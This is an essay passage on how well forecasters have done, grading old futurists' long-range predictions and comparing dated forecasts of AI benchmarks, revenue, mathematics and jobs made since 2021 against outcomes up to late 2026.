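The ideal record would begin with questions that someone other than the forecaster chose. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as level playing fields, because everyone answers the same questions and the organisers can compare the results. Tournaments also prevent forecasters from choosing easy questions or forgetting their failures. In the ideal record, each question would have a date and a test that an outsider could apply. The organisers would publish every answer, including the dull ones, and record what other experts expected at the time.

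Superforecasters come closest to having such records. In the tournament that made them famous, Tetlock's team answered more than 400 questions over four years. Their average Brier scores, which measure error, were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could use classified information. That record is long enough to rule out luck. But the questions were mostly about geopolitics and resolved within about a year, so it can't show how well the same people would forecast technology decades ahead.

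To support an outlier forecast about AI, a record would also need at least 20 or so independent questions on which the forecaster clearly disagreed with the consensus. The forecaster would have to be more accurate on these questions than a simple continuation of past trends, with few false alarms. Some people who forecast AI progress are now building such records over a year or two, although their questions overlap a good deal.

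Almost nobody has a long record of long-range forecasts. A person who starts making 20-year forecasts at 25 will see only two full 20-year periods by age 65. They could make 50 forecasts at the start of each period, but many of those would depend on the same wars, recessions and inventions. Some futurists left lists of dated predictions that are now old enough to score, but few gave probabilities.

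Even fewer forecasters have correctly predicted a major break in a long trend more than once without also predicting many breaks that never came. No forecaster today can have such a record for the largest breaks. Hanson counts only three past transitions on the scale of the one he expects from brain emulation, and the most recent, the arrival of industry, began before anyone now alive was born.

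## How futurists' old long-range predictions turned out

Many predictions made decades ago can now be checked, and several people have graded them. The hit rates they report range from 3% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from who did the grading and what they counted as a hit.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hired the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Critics of long-range forecasting say that people remember only the thinkers who got big things right. These three were famous for entertaining fiction, so grading their non-fiction would largely avoid that problem. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the method and results.

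Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find related to technology. Graders marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with a time horizon of at least 30 years, and its last three columns leave out the ambiguous ones.

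| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Technology only | "Difficult" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 11 of 15 | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 85 of 167 | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 14 of 34 | 1 of 17 |

Together, the three writers were right 44% of the time, or 37% if ambiguous predictions count as failures. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would study documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

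Whether 44% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, which Arb's graders tried to rate from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). "Difficult" in the table means 4 or 5. But the graders were guessing, decades later, what had seemed obvious when the predictions were made, and some of the ratings look wrong. Arb's spreadsheet gives a 1 to Clarke's 1986 description of a patient who started "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002. It gives a 2, the rating for expert consensus, to his 1960 suggestion that even the bulkiest cargo might one day go by air.

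Missing dates also make predictions hard to grade. Clarke wrote in 1960 that surgeons would certainly operate on patients a world away some day. He gave no year, so Arb assigned 1997 and marked him wrong. Arb also used 1997 for his remark that "we may one day have machines" that build solid objects from the atoms upwards, and marked it right because of 3D printing. A stricter grader would exclude that remark, because a claim that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong.

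Karnofsky argued that people forecasting advanced AI have worked much harder than these writers did, and that even forecasts no better than theirs would be worth taking seriously. The results count against the view that nobody can say anything useful about the world 50 years ahead. They don't supply a starting probability for a fast takeoff, because the 44% covers both bold claims and tame ones, such as Clarke's correct prediction in 1986 that nearly every American home would have a video player by 2019. The sample may also still have some selection bias, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly was less likely to become one of the "Big Three".

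### Futurists from Wikipedia's list

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. Luu went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions that were old enough to check, taking them as written and counting near misses as wrong. Most of the futurists had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too far ahead to score meaningfully. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 of 59) and Michio Kaku 3%.

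These futurists relied heavily on trends, especially in computing, without asking what would keep them going or what people would do with the results. In 1998 Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. The price did fall, but people had little use for more lines once they had mobile phones and the internet. Gerard O'Neill studied his predecessors' mistakes, decided that they had been too timid about spaceflight, and predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010.

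Nobody on the list had a good record, so Luu looked elsewhere for people to compare them with. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and scored 50%. In memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives made predictions without dates to grade them against, but they foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by accepting bets that other people were unwise to offer.

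Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their field in detail, could see how one development would affect another, and openly criticised their own past mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially, and to keep using the same method after it had failed. Tetlock found a similar contrast, between foxes and hedgehogs, in quite different material.

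The comparison is biased, as Luu acknowledged, because Luu chose the good predictors by recalling people who had been right. Detailed knowledge of an industry doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Steve Ballmer, who led Microsoft after Gates, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Caplan's method would be little help in finding a correct outlier, because someone who bets only on near-certainties won't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

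Luu also took a quick look at pessimists, who seemed to do no better. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, which several groups have graded. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them separately. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions for 2009, of which he counted 147.

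| Year predicted | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | About a quarter | About two-thirds |

Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. When a critic said that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, he replied that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. Kurzweil knows best what he meant, but he also had a strong interest in being judged right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out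 that his enterprises, including a training institute that charged $15,000 for nine days, depended on the credibility of his vision.

Another futurist also graded forecasts generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist reports judging 66% of their own team's forecasts from the 1990s correct and 22% "essentially correct".

The drop in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 predictions is consistent with forecasts getting worse the further ahead they look, although the later predictions may also have been bolder. The volunteers unanimously called five statements false, all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. The statement they rated truest was that a human underclass would still exist. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had done worst on hardware and biology, such as chips made from carbon nanotubes, and much better on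 software, such as speech recognition and translation. Some of that software had become good only in the previous few years.

People disagree about the score even when they use the same volunteers' ratings. Luu averaged the ratings for each 2019 statement and found that only three of the 105, about 3%, came out closest to "true". That test is very strict. If 20 volunteers call a statement true (1), ten call it weakly true (2) and four call it false (5), the average is 1.76, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most of the volunteers chose "true". Armstrong avoided this problem by adding up all the individual ratings, but his method gives more weight to statements that more people rated.

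### Right half the time, but certain

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was among the most respected works of its kind. Richard Albright assessed its forecasts in a 2002 paper. According to Karnofsky, about 45% proved accurate, close to the figures for Asimov and Clarke. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the subject for Open Philanthropy, took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% sure of each forecast, and so concluded that they were grossly overconfident.

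Karnofsky drew a different lesson, that people can often make interesting predictions with a 40% to 50% chance of coming true but then present them as near-certainties. If 45% of a list comes true, someone who gave every item 90% gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for giving every item 50%. A reader could therefore use such a list by keeping the ideas and ignoring the stated confidence. That works only if the forecasts weren't obvious, which can't be judged from a hit rate. Muehlhauser surveyed the field and found two more papers with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and the difference could simply reflect how hard the questions were.

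### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range and the median estimate if the source was a group of experts. He did not adjust dates that were for slightly weaker or much stronger AI.

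Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were often 50 years apart, so most of them must be badly wrong whenever it arrives. They also resembled predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

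Non-experts chose the same range of about 20 years as experts did, though few of them had careers in AI to protect. This weakens the popular explanation that researchers choose 20 years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important and too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Perhaps people say 20 years when they mean "not soon, but in time to matter". Forecasts made in 2026 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 don't fit this pattern, so the old joke that AI is always 20 years away is not an argument against them.

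Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About one in six would do so by chance if predictions were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after. The data therefore give the idea little support, though they don't rule out a looser tendency to expect AI at some point before one dies.

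Most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala couldn't measure the predictions' accuracy. They acknowledge that two groups can make similar-looking predictions and still differ in how many come true. They found no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this result because AI experts get almost no feedback on such predictions, and people seldom develop good judgement without it.

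### One sentence, two verdicts

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Whether he was right depends on what he meant by "space travel".

| Reading | What had happened by 1999 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some people will travel in space | Astronauts had orbited the Earth and walked on the Moon | Right |
| Ordinary people will travel in space | No routine passenger service existed | Wrong |

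Arb marked Heinlein's prediction wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein had written it eight years before the first satellite and hadn't mentioned mass travel. One of Arb's researchers replied that mass travel was in the context. Just before the prediction, a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, she'll go to the Moon and like it. The context supports Arb's reading, but someone who saw only the predicting sentence in a spreadsheet would probably side with the reader.

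The same reader challenged Arb's decision to mark as correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The reader thought the prediction was plainly wrong, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous.

Changing one verdict hardly affects the score of a large sample. If Arb had accepted the first objection, Heinlein's overall score would have risen from 32% to 33%. But if it changed one of his 16 "difficult" misses to a hit, his score on difficult predictions would double, from 6% to 12%. The bold predictions that matter most for judging outliers are the fewest, so their scores depend most on individual verdicts. A consistently strict or lenient grader can greatly change the score of even a large sample. That probably explains much of the gap between Luu's 7% for Kurzweil and the 42% from Armstrong's volunteers, although the two sets of predictions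 were not the same.

### Timing, feasibility and social effects

The graders disagreed about scores but found similar kinds of mistakes. Futurists expected most things too soon. Scientific American drew this lesson from Asimov's 1964 predictions, and the 2019 results for Kurzweil point the same way, as do Clarke's and Heinlein's hopes for space. Some predictions marked wrong may turn out to have been early. In 1986 Clarke wrote that computers which program computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain, and Arb marked this wrong for 2019. AI systems now write a great deal of software, so a grader today might judge it less harshly.

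Futurists did better at predicting what would be technically possible. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that they judged feasibility far more accurately than the educated elite of their day, who almost always greatly underestimated it. He had read widely but hadn't done a systematic survey. When a technology's feasibility was still unknown, he relied partly on which way expert opinion was moving. Claims about feasibility are also hard to refute because they don't include a date by which the technology must exist.

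Futurists did worst at predicting what people would do with a technology. In Arb's figures, the three writers got 51% of their predictions about technical capability right (110 of 216), compared with 35% of their predictions about technology's effects on the economy and culture (61 of 173). A reader of Muehlhauser's essay gave the example of airships. For two centuries people imagined that airships would capture cities and sink navies, but when working airships arrived they could do neither. A predicted use can also become common without a new invention. Kurzweil's predictions that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely were false in 2019 but came true in many places in 2020 because of the pandemic.

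If this pattern holds for whole brain emulation, the claim that it is possible deserves more trust than any predicted date for it, and Hanson's account of the economy that would follow deserves the least. These hit rates don't include developments that futurists failed to predict. Asimov's failure to predict the internet, for example, doesn't count as a wrong prediction.

### What a study of bold predictions would need

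None of these studies compared bold predictions with what experts of the time expected. Arb's difficulty ratings came closest, but they were guesses made afterwards. Without that comparison, a hit rate can't show whether outliers are worth listening to. Suppose experts had given each of 100 bold predictions a 5% chance, and 20 came true. The people who made the predictions would have been wrong 80% of the time, but anyone who relied on the experts would have badly underestimated the chances. If the experts had given each prediction a 30% chance, the same 20 hits would mean that the experts had overestimated the chances.

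To make the comparison, researchers would have to learn what experts thought at the time, from old surveys, committee reports or textbooks. They would also need to include people who predicted that little would change. For each prediction, someone who had read the surrounding text but not checked the outcome should write down what would count as a hit. Another person could then look up what happened.

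The labor of checking old predictions used to be a serious obstacle, since Arb spent about eight person-weeks on three authors. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model repeat the work on a single newspaper article by Asimov. It found ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those ten the same score. Spicer thought better instructions could raise the agreement to about 90%. Language models could do much of the searching, but they are trained on text about later events, so their judgments of what once seemed unlikely may be unreliable.

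## How forecasts of AI progress made since 2021 turned out

Since 2021, several projects have collected dated forecasts about AI, with probabilities, and later published how they turned out. They recorded what informed people expected at the time, which studies of older futurists couldn't do, so readers can check whether the outliers or the middle of each group were more accurate. Forecasters in the middle usually underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. But most of the boldest forecasts with short deadlines failed, and people who expected little effect on growth and jobs have been right so far.

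### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four standard tests, or benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, assigned probabilities to possible scores for each June from 2022 to 2025. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level.

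| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The misses were partly excusable because the prizes were only about $20 per person for each question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. The team gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the score AI had already reached by June 2022.

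The system that scored 50.3% on MATH came out on the day the question closed and raised the record from about 7%. If its developers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too high rather than too low.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the next year's results with his own forecasts and those of several groups. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was a little above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year running.

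Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts below himself and Metaculus, and its superforecasters below the experts. This part of the ranking is weaker because the XPT didn't collect forecasts for 2023. He had to compare its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts made in August 2023, so he was judging it partly against other forecasts rather than outcomes.

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing news earlier rather than from better judgement. In their first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They hadn't foreseen the jump to 50%, which came at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. One person who took part in both contests declined to forecast MMLU because they had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 for months before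 the public did.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. For four measures of AI capability, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
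| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts had thought each one two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all of these technologies, including AI, which made their forecasts more accurate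 on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

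Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Departing from the median was therefore usually a mistake on these questions, although the median was too low for the four AI results.

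The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who did well on the first 38 questions were about as likely to be worried about human extinction as those who did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust.

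### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, a project called the AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with the AI Digest and the group behind *AI 2027*. Most of the 421 forecasters found the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter. They were themselves outliers compared with AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

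| Measure | Known at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
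| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than Hypermind's had been, but they were far off on Cybench. Some forecasters had thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores there, because a system that is good at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny.

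The final median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because so much of the year's unexpected progress came before the survey closed. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. People who answered a few weeks later could take the new score into account, and they made much higher forecasts.

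Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason the difference was small is that people who expect human-level machines later don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Some expect high scores but doubt that the scores are much help in predicting how soon AI will be able to replace workers.

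### LEAP and the leap in mathematics

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, compared many people's forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. His review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred.

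After joining the panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel forecast lower scores. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's self-selected volunteers, who made their forecasts more than six months before the panel, were therefore far more accurate about this benchmark than a panel chosen for its expertise. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, Todd's above-average forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

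Another LEAP forecast was out of date almost immediately. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By Todd's account, AI had reached three hours that same month. Todd had forecast six hours by December, and in October that still looked about right.

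Todd gives two reasons why his earlier forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated each percentage point as an equal amount of progress. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% should be treated as similar to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

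Forecasters who did well one year could still do poorly the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, her forecast about the length of software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. Cotra also concluded that mathematical results from that summer had refuted her forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she checked, she found the case less clear.

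Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

If a typical respondent saw the same chance of success each year, a median 30 years away would imply a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% over two years. By that standard, the result was roughly a one in 20 surprise. A well-calibrated group that answers many questions should have a few surprises like that, but several in a row, all in the same direction, would suggest that its dates are too late.

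Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts put the chance at 60% by 2040. That forecast came closer, although the question was easier to satisfy because it also counted substantial help from AI. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

AI researchers had already been changing their minds quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That forecast concerns the 2040s, so it can't be checked yet, but it could only have moved that far in one year if the first answer had been poorly thought out.

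### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains unusually many predictions that outsiders can check for an outlier forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the scenario, and estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they thought the figure was closer to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged.

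The scenario covers about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, its events would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months and end around December 2028.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Date when the leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
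| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The scenario also described AI agents that would impress people in 2025 but prove unreliable and struggle to find many users, which was broadly right. It was less accurate about mid-2026, when it expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and give them far more computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign that this has happened. The scenario also predicted more public concern about AI than a survey has since recorded, which the update calls the scenario's biggest predictive error.

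The forecasters graded themselves, and an outside grader could reasonably arrive at a somewhat different pace, because several of their choices affected the result. In February, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that method was worse and led with the lower number. In August they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor SWE-bench result, so part of the later improvement may come from the change in the list. They also found that AI was speeding up programming less than the scenario had supposed, mainly because they had overestimated the speedup at the start.

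Even a pace of 65% would make the scenario a better guide to 2025 and 2026 than most of the expert forecasts above. In the scenario, AI takes over the research in 2027, which sharply speeds up progress. Every prediction graded so far is about the period before that, so the pace is much weaker evidence about 2027.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In 2025, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone who didn't check its date might take it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. Alexander had helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, so his praise isn't independent, but the essay was public long before the events it described.

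### Bold forecasts that failed

Jessica Taylor's yearly post *2025 in AI predictions* quotes people's predictions in their original words and grades those whose dates have passed. Nine of the 12 forecasts it grades for 2025 overestimated AI progress.

| Who | What they predicted | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, in 2024 | AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
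| Victor Taelin, a programmer, in 2024 | His company would have AI that proves theorems as well as he does | End of 2025 | False |
| Aidan McLau, in 2024 | A 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem | End of 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | False |
| An anonymous commentator, in 2025 | AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam | End of 2025 | 37.2% |

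Musk later said that superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Another forecaster said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI, meaning AI that can do all jobs, by the end of 2026. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that is completely certain and wrong, so no later success could make up for it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses language models to check its verdicts, records similar failures. It tracks 12 prominent forecasts and has settled five. Four of those were wrong, including Musk's, Amodei's and a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, was correct.

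Both collections over-represent the most striking claims. Taylor points out that people who make notable short-term predictions about AI are more likely to expect impressive results, so nine misses out of 12 is not a fair measure of how accurate everyone who was optimistic about 2025 was.

A missed deadline also doesn't show how far off a forecast was. No AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, so McLau's forecast failed. A researcher who had given that event a 1% chance would have had a much better Brier score, 0.0001 against McLau's 0.36. Yet OpenAI announced its AI's solution nine months after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the median date in the AI Impacts survey. McLau's forecast would have been more useful to someone planning a career in mathematics.

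Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. That would have worked better than ignoring them, but Musk's statement about AI smarter than any human is too vague for anyone to tell how late it is.

### Sceptical forecasts that failed

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said AI systems that were "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

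Marcus did better with a forecast that had a clear test. In 2025 he predicted that no single AI system would complete more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of the year, and Taylor marked this correct. She marked one of her own sceptical forecasts wrong. In 2023 she gave a short puzzle about repeated words and predicted that, even if AI solved that puzzle by 2025, AI would fail on something similar that people find easy.

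Superforecasters were the largest group of sceptics to be wrong about the olympiad. They gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, for a logarithmic score of 3.8 (lower is better). The experts gave 8.6% and scored 2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7.

Lists of failed forecasts can also mislead because some forecasts are settled sooner than others. A forecast that AI will not do something before 2040 can be proved wrong in any year before then, but nobody can confirm it until 2040. The long-range sceptical forecasts settled so far are therefore all failures, and any that will prove correct are still unsettled. Bold forecasts with short deadlines fill the early lists of misses because they come due first.

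### Revenue, growth and jobs

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the AI Digest's survey, many expected it to double or triple in a year. The survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. LEAP's superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

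Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that there hasn't been one. This is compatible with the growth in AI companies' revenue. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of annual US output, so their sales can multiply several times before they make much difference to national figures.

People who expected large effects on jobs have done badly so far. Taylor's collection includes a forecast that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That number tests only the conclusion Hinton drew about jobs, not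 his underlying claim about AI's ability.

The forecast of little change on jobs and growth was the easy one to make because it continued the existing trend. It could also have come from people who think AI will never have a large economic effect or from people who expect one in 2030. Matthew Barnett, for example, predicted in 2025 that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around 2029, but that US growth wouldn't exceed 15% in any year up to then. Events so far fit both predictions.

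### How much a few years of results can support

Many AI results surprised forecasters, but a few causes account for many of them. Language models suddenly became much better at mathematics in 2022, and progress in general sped up in 2024. Anyone who happened to expect either change would have beaten the median on many questions at once.

If the XPT's four AI results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four depended on how fast language models were improving, the odds would be only about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower one for the three language benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

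The errors also haven't always gone in the same direction. An analysis of Metaculus's AI questions from before 2022 found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. The AI Digest's forecasters and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast of AI progress may also correct an error that forecasters have already corrected themselves. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but by spring 2026 their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

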